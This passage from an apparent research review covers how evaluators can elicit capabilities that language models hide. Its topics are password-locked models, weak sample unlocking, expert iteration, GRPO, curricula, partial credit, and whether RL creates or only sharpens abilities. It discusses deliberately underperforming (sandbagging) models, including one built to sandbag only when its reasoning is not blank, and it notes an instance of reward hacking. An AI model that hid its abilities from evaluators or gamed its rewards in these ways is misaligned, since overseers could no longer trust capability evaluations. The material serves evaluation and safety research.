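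### Weak sample unlocking

Weak demonstrations can also raise a model's score when there seems to be nothing in them to learn. In a control experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the same weak performer that the models were already imitating. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although this training should have changed nothing. Training repeatedly on a few weak answers could also raise accuracy more than training on many different ones. The researchers call the effect "weak sample unlocking".

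A follow-up experiment used a much weaker model to password-lock DeepSeek Math 7B, a model specialised in mathematics. After 200 steps of training on the weak model's answers to just two problems, the locked model's accuracy on a sample of 100 problems rose above the level set by the lock.

The team found evidence against three possible explanations. The first was that so much repetition acts as noise and damages the lock before it damages the ability, but further tests suggested this was unlikely to be the main cause. The second was that learning to respond to a password makes a model behave oddly, but the effect also appeared in models that had learned to imitate the weak model without any password. The third was that memorising an answer makes a model less random in general, and that its least random behaviour happens to be correct. If so, training the locked model to imitate less random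 weak answers should have reduced the effect, but it did not.

The best-supported explanation is that even a weak model's poor answers contain some tokens that a capable model would have been more likely to write. Memorising those tokens pushes the locked model back towards its capable behaviour. Answers from better weak models, which presumably contain more of these tokens, had a larger effect. When the researchers removed the tokens from the training, the effect shrank by about half. Nobody has established what causes the rest of the effect. One untested suggestion is that the model comes to treat the two memorised answers as exceptions, and for everything else returns to what it knew before the lock.

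The effect was much weaker in DeepSeek Coder 7B, a related model trained for programming, although the lock may have worked less well in that model from the outset. Similar training did not make GPT-3.5 Turbo more willing to answer harmful questions. Greenblatt and colleagues found no clear sign of the effect in the tiny models that learned their lock from the start. Whoever builds a lock can also train against the effect by making the model memorise a few weak answers at intervals. This worked in their tests, but the effect returned after fine-tuning on a larger set of weak answers.

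The method is easy to try, since evaluators can easily get two bad answers even in a secret field. A jump in the score would be a reason to look for hidden ability, but no change would mean very little because the method often fails. The researchers describe their follow-up results as preliminary and possibly affected by bugs. The effect is also too small to account for the gains from good demonstrations on the same models.

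### When the demonstrator cannot supply the reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. A weaker model may be able to write a passable answer but not the reasoning a stronger model would use to reach it. For now, evaluators can instead train on readable reasoning written by a person or by a model they trust. That would stop working if future models reasoned in an idiosyncratic form of English that others couldn't imitate, or in internal numbers instead of words.

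To test elicitation without expert demonstrations, researchers in 2026 instructed gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to fail olympiad mathematics problems and do its best on everything else. They then tried to restore its mathematics performance, mostly by training it on other tasks such as programming. A weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the training answers but no reasoning.

In one method, researchers had the stronger model write its own reasoning and then trained it to give the weaker model's answer. This made the model worse at mathematics, even when it wasn't instructed to fail. The reasoning and the answer often didn't match. In one programming problem, the model planned to prepare a table of prime factors, but the demonstrated program didn't prepare one. The damage largely disappeared when the researchers kept only the examples in which reasoning and answer agreed.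 It grew when they had the model reason at greater length, because a more detailed plan contained more steps that the answer could contradict. If the reasoning were unreadable, an evaluator could not filter out the mismatches.

The second method used RL to reward the model for any reasoning that made the demonstrated answer more likely. It recovered nearly full performance when the answers came from an honest copy of the same model, but an evaluator who had such a copy would not need the method. It failed when the answers came from GPT-4.1 nano.

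The third and most promising method left the reasoning blank and trained only on the answers. It restored much of the model's mathematical performance, but apparently because the training made the model less likely to follow its instructions, including the instruction to fail. Training it to chat like a pirate also restored performance. When the instruction to fail appeared only during the test, neither pirate chat nor ordinary programming examples still helped. Examples in which the model ignored a user's request did help, whether the request was to write faulty code or to add pirate comments. A model that underperformed for its own reasons would have no such instruction to ignore.

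Blank reasoning also makes training look different from normal use, so a model could perform well when its reasoning is blank and hold back otherwise. The researchers tried to build such a model, but training with blank reasoning still removed the sandbagging. They do not take this as proof that a more robust version is impossible.

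## Training on the model's own attempts when answers can be checked

When nobody can demonstrate a task well but a checker can recognise success, the model can be trained on its own successful attempts. The model wrote both the reasoning and the answers in these attempts, so they avoid the mismatch between the two that GPT-4.1 nano's demonstrations caused. But the model must sometimes succeed before training can start, and on hard tasks, getting those first successes is often the main obstacle.

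### Expert iteration

The simplest method of this kind is expert iteration, which works in rounds:

1. The model attempts a batch of problems.
2. The checker scores each attempt.
3. The trainer keeps the best attempts and discards the rest.
4. The model trains on the kept attempts with SFT, as if they were demonstrations.

The improved model then attempts a new batch. Its attempts should be better, and so should the next set of examples. The rounds continue until the scores stop rising.

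*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed the method for the board game Hex. A search program ran 10,000 simulations before each move, and a neural network learned to predict the moves it chose. The program then used the network's predictions to focus on promising lines of play. With this guidance, it won 97% of its games against the unguided version, while doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The stronger program then produced better moves for the network to imitate. The final system started with no examples of human play and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

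The method can improve the network because a long search finds better moves than the network picks without searching. With language models, repeated sampling and a checker usually replace the search. If the model writes a correct solution in only one attempt out of ten and the trainer keeps only that one, the model trains on work that is better than its average.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a version of the loop to improve a language model's reasoning. They had thousands of questions with correct answers but almost no worked solutions. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. They kept the reasoning only if the answer was right, fine-tuned the original model on that reasoning, and had the fine-tuned model attempt the questions again. Restarting from the original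 model each round reduced the risk that it would memorise its examples.

On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6% with the worked examples in its prompt and 68.8% after the loop. Training it on the correct answers without any reasoning gave 60.0%. The loop did better even though it left out about 30% of the questions, which the model never answered correctly.

A model can still reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. These questions had five options, so a guess would be right about a fifth of the time, and the trainer would keep the reasoning that came before it. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more varied to collect more successes, the final model got worse, because more of the correct answers followed from bad reasoning. They consider yes-or-no questions a particular problem. Expert iteration therefore works best when a wrong method rarely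 produces a right answer.

### Why the starting success rate matters so much

Greenblatt and colleagues' 2024 experiments with password-locked models can be used to estimate when the training loop can start to work. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems once each, and the trainer kept the best 64 attempts. If the model's starting success rate is *p*, the first round produces 640*p* correct attempts on average.

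At *p* = 20%, the model produces 128 correct attempts, so all 64 training examples can be correct. At 1%, it produces about 6, and the other 58 examples are failures. Even so, the share that is correct rises from 1% of the attempts to 10% of the training examples. If the model then succeeded as often as its examples did, the next round would produce about 64 correct attempts, enough to fill the training set. Real models will not match their examples this exactly, but the calculation shows how a low success rate can grow quickly.

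At a success rate of 0.01%, about 94% of rounds contain no success at all. The trainer then can't use the checker's results to rank the attempts, and in the 2024 set-up it chose 64 failures at random. Over 50 rounds, the model would make 32,000 attempts and succeed about three times. Each success would be one example among 64, which may not teach the model enough to produce another before the budget runs out.

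If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, a trainer needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. This is 300 attempts at a success rate of 1%, 30,000 at 0.01% and 3 million at one in a million. By the same calculation, a model that fails all 100 attempts in a small test probably has a success rate below 3%, but the rate could be 1%, where expert iteration has a good chance of working, or 0.0001%, where it has almost none.

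An average success rate can also be misleading. A model that succeeds 1% of the time on each problem gives the trainer successful attempts across the whole range of problems. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others has the same average, but its successes all come from problems it can already do.

Experiments confirm that the starting success rate matters. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the rate by fine-tuning copies of a model, making one exact film quotation more likely in some copies and almost impossible in others. They then trained the copies with RL, giving a reward only when the whole quotation appeared. Copies that already produced it fairly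 often soon learned to produce it reliably, while those with a rate near zero learned nothing.

Clay and colleagues also tested models they had not altered in this way. Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and did not learn it. The two models differ in size and generation, so this does not establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. With more attempts per step, the smaller model might also have learned the quotation.

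### Group-relative rewards

Many recent RL runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Expert iteration learns only from the attempts it keeps. GRPO also learns from failures, by comparing several attempts at the same problem. The model attempts each problem *k* times, and the algorithm converts the score *r* of each attempt into an "advantage":

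advantage = (*r* − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A rare success has a large effect. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and one attempt out of 16 succeeds. The average score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure has one of about −0.26. If half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has one of −1.

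If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average of 0, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't affect what the model learns about the task. The same happens if all 16 succeed, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-failed group as the central case, because the model has not yet produced anything worth reinforcing. Groups with equal scores also have zero advantages in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation.

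A group is informative only if it contains both successes and failures. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is

1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

where *p*ᵏ is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed and (1 − *p*)ᵏ the chance that they all fail. The following table applies this to groups of 16 and compares it with expert iteration in the 2024 set-up.

| Starting success rate | Average successes in 640 attempts | Expert-iteration rounds with no success | Informative groups of 16 |
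|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | Almost none | 97% |
| 1% | 6.4 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.64 | 53% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.064 | 94% | 0.16% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses the same reasoning to define problems of medium difficulty as those where *p* is between 20% and 80%. In that range, at least 83.2% of groups of eight are informative. Larger groups help with harder problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per problem than related methods, because it judges each attempt only against the others. A group of 64 is informative about 47% of the time when *p* is 1%, but only about 0.6% of the time when *p* is 0.01%.

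*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, recommends recording the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score, starting from the first step, because learning can stop while other measurements still look normal. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO and found that performance was lower when the model failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (a correlation of −0.86). This does not prove that the failed groups caused the lower performance, because a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway.

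*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that discards groups whose attempts all score the same and samples replacements. This keeps the updates informative but still depends on finding some successes. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group scored, so a group of only failures makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts. The paper proves that, on average, this slightly raises the chance of success if small changes to the weights can affect that chance. When successes are extremely rare, small changes usually have very little effect on it, so the method probably helps little at success rates such as 0.01%.

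### Recovering locked abilities without demonstrations

In their RL experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues compared expert iteration with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same problem and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In plain DPO, the original locked model generated all the pairs. In iterated DPO, the model generated new pairs after each round of training, so the pairs could improve as the model did.

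Expert iteration ran for 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in total. Each form of DPO ran for 12 rounds, with two attempts at each of 1,100 problems per round, or 26,400 in total. One run took about three hours on a single H100 data-centre chip.

DPO depends on the starting success rate in the same way as GRPO, because the trainer discarded pairs with equal scores. If the success rate is *p*, the chance that two attempts get different scores is 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 20%, a round would give about 350 usable pairs, and at 1% about 22. At 0.01%, it would take four or five rounds to find one usable pair.

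Expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining faults in code, but only when the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. RL did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model, Pythia-1B, was so bad at the problems that the locked model rarely produced a solution worth reinforcing.

In the mathematics experiment, the model had an ability that it could not easily reach by trial and error. It could solve the problems when given the password, and one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of its performance. Without a demonstration, RL worked poorly even with an accurate checker and tens of thousands of attempts, because the model so seldom succeeded. An evaluator who had tried only RL could have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

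Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models to imitate a fixed random distribution of tokens, so that they produced nonsense without the password. RL again had no good behaviour to reinforce. However, one model scored above chance after its first round of DPO. The researchers found this very surprising and suspect it is related to weak sample unlocking, the unexplained improvement that can follow training on poor answers.

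The training technique can also cause a failure. The researchers tried PPO, an older and widely used RL algorithm, but struggled to get it to work. An evaluator who relied on a badly tuned algorithm could easily mistake the resulting failure for a lack of ability in the model.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to elicit than these. The weak models had learned from the strong model's answers, so even their failed attempts may have resembled good solutions closely enough for RL to improve on them. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real models may not explore enough for RL to do this. Eliciting abilities would be even harder with a model that deliberately avoided good attempts during training.

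### Starting with easier tasks

An evaluator who can't obtain expert demonstrations may still be able to raise the starting success rate. The easiest way is to make sure the checker isn't rejecting correct answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that requiring a particular answer format harmed the training of base models, which have only been pre-trained. Many of them could not follow the format at first, so the checker penalised attempts that were otherwise correct.

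If the model really does fail, training on easier versions of the task may help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle in which the model has to give the path from the centre of a branching network to the end of a particular branch. In the hard version, the network has ten branches of length ten, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded.

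The researchers tried four RL methods on the hard puzzle, three of which others had designed for sparse rewards. All four failed completely, but they all worked on an easy version with three short branches, where the model started at about 20%. The researchers then kept the ordinary RL algorithm and changed only the training problems for the hard puzzle, so that half of them had five branches of length five. The model learned to solve the hard puzzle as well. A model trained only on the five-branch puzzles already solved about 65% of the hard ones, which suggests it had learned a method that also worked on larger networks.

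Some easy puzzles didn't help the model learn the hard one. With two branches of length five, the model often learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of length two, it could look up the answer in the description of the network. In both cases it learned the easy half of the training set but still failed the hard half. When the researchers mixed all the versions, the model again learned the hard puzzle, so a trainer may not have to identify the most useful level of difficulty in advance.

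Easier examples can also help when nobody has ordered them by difficulty. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiments without hints, GPT-J usually made little progress on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

The evidence from the path puzzle comes from one small model and a task whose difficulty the researchers could adjust exactly. The difficulty of a dangerous task may not be adjustable in this way, and an evaluator who doesn't know how to do the task may not know which easier tasks require the same skill. Mixing many levels of difficulty reduces the need for this knowledge, but the mix must still include an easier task that teaches a method the harder task requires.

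### Giving partial credit

A checker can also score partial progress towards a solution, so the model can learn from the better attempts even when all of them fail. Software is well suited to this because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on an old browser game about building a factory that sorts robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress.

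The researchers then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped, and the model eventually solved nearly all the puzzles. This result does not settle whether the training revealed an ability or created one.

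An evaluator who stopped after 400 steps, before the jump, would have seen almost no progress and might have reported that the training had failed. Reaching 450 steps took about 346,000 attempts, at 768 per step, which is more than ten times the number in the 2024 expert-iteration runs.

Writing the checks for partial scores takes less expertise than demonstrating the whole task, but the writer has to know what a partly completed task looks like. *T1* (2026) describes training AI agents to carry out long tasks through a computer's command line. Too few attempts succeeded completely for a reward based only on complete success to be useful, so the trainers rewarded each attempt for the number of checks it passed. They could do this because they had built many checks into the tasks from the start. Another collection, TMax-15k, had too few checks for this approach.

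In other experiments, calculating the partial score required most of the answer. Clay and colleagues scored each attempt at their film quotation by the number of edits needed to turn it into the correct text. For a competition mathematics problem, they had a language model give credit for finding any of five parts of the known solution. They conclude that RL with such detailed and accurate rewards can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows at first. But an evaluator who had the exact text, or all the main steps of a solution, would already have something close to an expert demonstration.

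A trainer can try to avoid this by estimating how promising a partial solution is. The model completes the same partial solution several times, and the trainer counts how many completions succeed. This does not help if they all fail. Two of the methods that failed in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments used this approach. For one of them, the researchers also had better models complete the solutions. The scores for partial solutions then varied, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating characters or words. They suspect that the better models worked too differently from the one they were meant to guide.

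Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, also found that the completions accounted for 91% of all tokens generated in training. Partial credit improved Qwen2.5-1.5B faster per training update than ordinary GRPO did, but left it 14.3 percentage points behind when both methods used the same number of tokens. This comparison matters most when the model already succeeds often enough for GRPO to work. If GRPO has no successes to learn from, partial credit may still be worth the extra tokens.

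Graded scores made less difference to Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models. For code, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate each answer, and for explanations of faults, they measured how close each answer was to the reference. Both kinds of score sped up training slightly but did not change the overall results. The ratings eventually made the code worse because the model could earn a high rating with a wrong program, which is an example of reward hacking.

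### Giving hints

A trainer can give the model a hint to make a successful attempt more likely, then remove the hint before training the model on that attempt. Zelikman and colleagues did this for questions that GPT-J got wrong. They told the model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on the question and the reasoning, without the hint.

On two-digit addition, this raised accuracy from below 1% to 32% in one round. After 16 rounds, accuracy across sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning. On the common-sense questions, hints raised the final score from 68.8% to 72.5%. On school mathematics problems, they raised it only from 10.1% to 10.7%. They added usable solutions for just 0.5% of the training problems there, so knowing the answer evidently didn't help the model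 much when it couldn't work out the steps.

Giving the model the answer as a hint requires no extra knowledge when the checker is an answer key. When success is checked by running tests or detecting a crash, the trainer may have no answer to reveal. Such hints also weaken the check, because if the model has already been given the answer, reaching it is little evidence that the reasoning is sound.

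More detailed hints help the model more but require more expertise to write. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. A longer beginning usually makes success more likely, so the method adjusts the length until the model succeeds at roughly the desired rate. This let the model learn from many problems that had been too hard for GRPO. However, the method needs a correct solution, which is the expert demonstration the evaluator lacks. An amateur who can complete only the early steps of a task might supply a usable beginning, although the paper did not test this.

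### Starting with mediocre demonstrations

A short stage of SFT on imperfect answers can also prepare a model for RL. The answers only need to raise the success rate enough for RL to improve it further, so they can be worse than those the evaluator eventually hopes to elicit. If SFT raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2%, the model would still fail 98% of the time, but the share of informative groups of 16 attempts would rise from 1.6% to about 28%.

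The direct evidence for this comes from the two-stage experiments described earlier, in which Greenblatt and colleagues gave models locked to perform like Pythia-1B a few answers from the somewhat better Pythia-7B before starting RL. The SFT stage had to be short, possibly because longer training makes the model's attempts more like the demonstrator's and leaves RL with less variety to choose from. An evaluator who doesn't know when to switch to RL could save several versions of the model during SFT and run RL from each.

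## Whether this training reveals an ability or creates one

When RL raises a model's score, the model may have acquired a new ability, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. This matters because evaluators want to know whether testing a model before RL can put an upper bound on what an attacker could train it to do. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, an evaluator can let the starting model attempt each task many times and treat the tasks it never solves as out of reach of RL. No test of the starting model can establish that bound if RL can create abilities.

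### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually study this question with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For a model that succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Since nobody knows *p* exactly, researchers generate *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* successes and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

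where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants to know pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Using the observed success rate of 20% in the first formula gives 0.49. This shortcut is too low on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions.

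### Evidence that RL mainly sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when given tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

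The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, while the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about 5 percentage points. The evidence that RL did not widen the range of solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that RL narrowed it. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three of them matched or slightly exceeded the starting model at 256 attempts.

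They also checked which problems each model could solve. On 30 competition problems from 2024, one starting model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

Unlike RL, fine-tuning on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised the score at every number of attempts, which suggests that the demonstrations taught the model something that RL had not. If this pattern held for dangerous tasks, an attacker without such demonstrations could not train a model to do anything it didn't already do occasionally.

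Some newer studies also suggest that RL mainly brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, the study found that longer training also modestly improved reasoning. In a test from *What Broke & Why*, a model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts before RL and 19 afterwards, and none of the ten unsolved problems became solvable. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, though it concedes that the sample was small and that a very different training recipe might do better.

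A starting model can also fail because it runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. By this standard, RL rarely extended what a model could solve.

### Evidence that RL can create an ability

The strongest claims for expansion on ordinary benchmarks come from longer training. ProRL, a 2025 training recipe, combined more training steps with a broad mix of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, an earlier copy that keeps training from drifting too far. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites it as evidence that prolonged RL can produce a model that solves problems the starting model did not solve even with extensive sampling. Training length could plausibly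 matter this much. In Sun and colleagues' robot-factory puzzles, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before it jumped, and the run in the table above ended at 450 steps.

The question is hard to settle with benchmarks because nobody knows exactly what a model saw in pre-training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing tasks. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave each a meaningless name. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they used RL to train it on problems that apply one function to the result of another, hiding the definitions and scoring only the final answer. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

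A model trained with RL on pairs of functions scored about 30% on chains of three, compared with 5% for a model trained with RL on single functions only. On chains of four, the scores were about 15% and 1%. Contrary to what Yue and colleagues had found, the RL-trained model's lead over the starting model on chains of five grew with more attempts, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The lead shrank as usual on single functions and pairs, where the starting model already did well given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide the new skill.

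The skill also transferred to an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on the string problems raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned basic arithmetic skills. An attacker might therefore get some improvement on a task that has no available checker by training on harmless combined tasks, provided the model knows the component skills.

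Expert iteration did much worse than RL on the same pairs of functions. It reached 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for RL, and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. Abdulsalam and colleagues, who made a similar comparison, offer an explanation. Expert iteration copies everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid steps, while GRPO makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes. An evaluator who tried only expert iteration could therefore miss an ability that GRPO would produce.

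Abdulsalam and colleagues had even more control over what their model knew, because they trained a small model from scratch on known rules for rewriting strings. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed valid shortcuts that combined several rules. The starting model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step, and found that the model had learned valid shortcuts during RL that were not among the steps in its earlier training. These shortcuts became more common than single-rule steps only after about 12,500 training iterations.

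The token limit makes this result slightly less striking, because with a higher limit the starting model might have solved some of the hard problems by a longer method. But the researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model found solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found within 1,024.

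Two other recent studies report expansion but allowed far fewer attempts, too few to rule out the late catch-up that Yue and colleagues observed. In *KARL* (2026), an AI agent scored better with two attempts after RL than with sixteen before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a partly pre-trained model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that RL merely sharpens a model when SFT has already shown it solutions to the same problems.

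RL also does not automatically teach a model to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills did not reliably help with problems that required combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models need practice on combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) provided such practice by chaining pairs of mathematics problems, and reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three rose from 40.3% to 69.4%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), practice during RL improved performance on long chains only if the model had first seen solved two-part examples in SFT, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

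Most of these findings are compatible. RL seems to mainly make existing abilities more reliable when the starting model already solves most of the problems given enough attempts. It can teach the model to solve new problems when the model knows the component skills but rarely combines them, and gets practice on simpler combinations. Many dangerous tasks, including long cyberattacks, combine component skills. The number of tasks a starting model solves in a thousand attempts is therefore useful evidence about what RL could bring out, but not a safe upper bound.

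### Lucky guesses and random rewards

Pass@k can also overstate what the starting model knows. If a problem has a thousand equally plausible answers, blind guessing will find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The starting model may then appear to catch up with the RL-trained one only because it had more chances to guess. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits *k* to 32 for this reason.

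In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked that model's reliability by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after RL at every number of attempts up to 1,024, so RL had only appeared to narrow the range of problems it could solve because the starting model had reached some correct answers by luck.

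But guessing cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They saw the same catch-up in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but rewarded its attempts at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of this ability already. Models from the Llama and OLMo families usually gained little from such rewards or got worse.

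Much of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often as part of its reasoning. It already did this in 65% of its answers before RL, and those answers were more often correct, although it could not run the code. RL with random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claims of improved reasoning after RL should at least beat what good prompting achieves without training.

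Researchers disagree about why random rewards have this effect. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, and Shao and colleagues show that this limit can favour behaviour already common in the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), other researchers consider this bias too small to explain the gains, and some blame memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On competition problems written after the models' training data ended, most of the gain from random rewards disappeared, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage.

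Given these results, a large gain after RL is poor evidence that the rewards taught the model anything. An evaluator can check by repeating the training with random rewards, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes as a way to find dormant abilities. If the score still rises, the model probably already had the ability. If it doesn't, the evaluator learns little, because the method fails on many models.

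### A model that succeeds once in a million attempts

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in a million attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a problem as within a model's capability if the model would solve it at least once with unlimited attempts. By this definition, the model is capable of the task, but so is almost every other model, because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution.

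A test with 1,000 attempts would have the opposite problem. About 99.9% of such tests would record no success, and an evaluator might conclude that the model was incapable. Whether that conclusion is safe depends partly on how much each attempt costs. An attacker needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the search costs $30,000. The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a search using that many would cost $300 million at the same price.

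The attacker also has to recognise which attempts succeeded. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that pass@k is equivalent to choosing the best of *k* attempts with a perfect checker. If the attacker's checker wrongly approves one failure in 10,000, then 3 million attempts produce about 300 false successes and three real ones. The false successes matter little if the attacker can test each candidate in seconds, but a great deal if each test takes weeks or alerts the target.

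The reason success is rare also matters. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. A model that guesses a random six-digit code succeeds about as often. Training that raised the first model's success rate to 90% per step would raise its overall rate to about 12%, while no training would help the second model guess the code. An attacker who could check each step and repeat it until it worked would need about 40 attempts at individual steps to complete the task with the first model. An evaluator could tell the two models apart by scoring each step separately.

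A single success can also serve as a demonstration. GRPO would almost never find one at this rate, but an attacker who found one by sampling could fine-tune the model on it. One good demonstration was often enough to restore most of a password-locked model's ability. If the success came from an ability the model seldom uses, the attacker might need to search only once, but if it came from luck, fine-tuning would teach the model little beyond that one answer.

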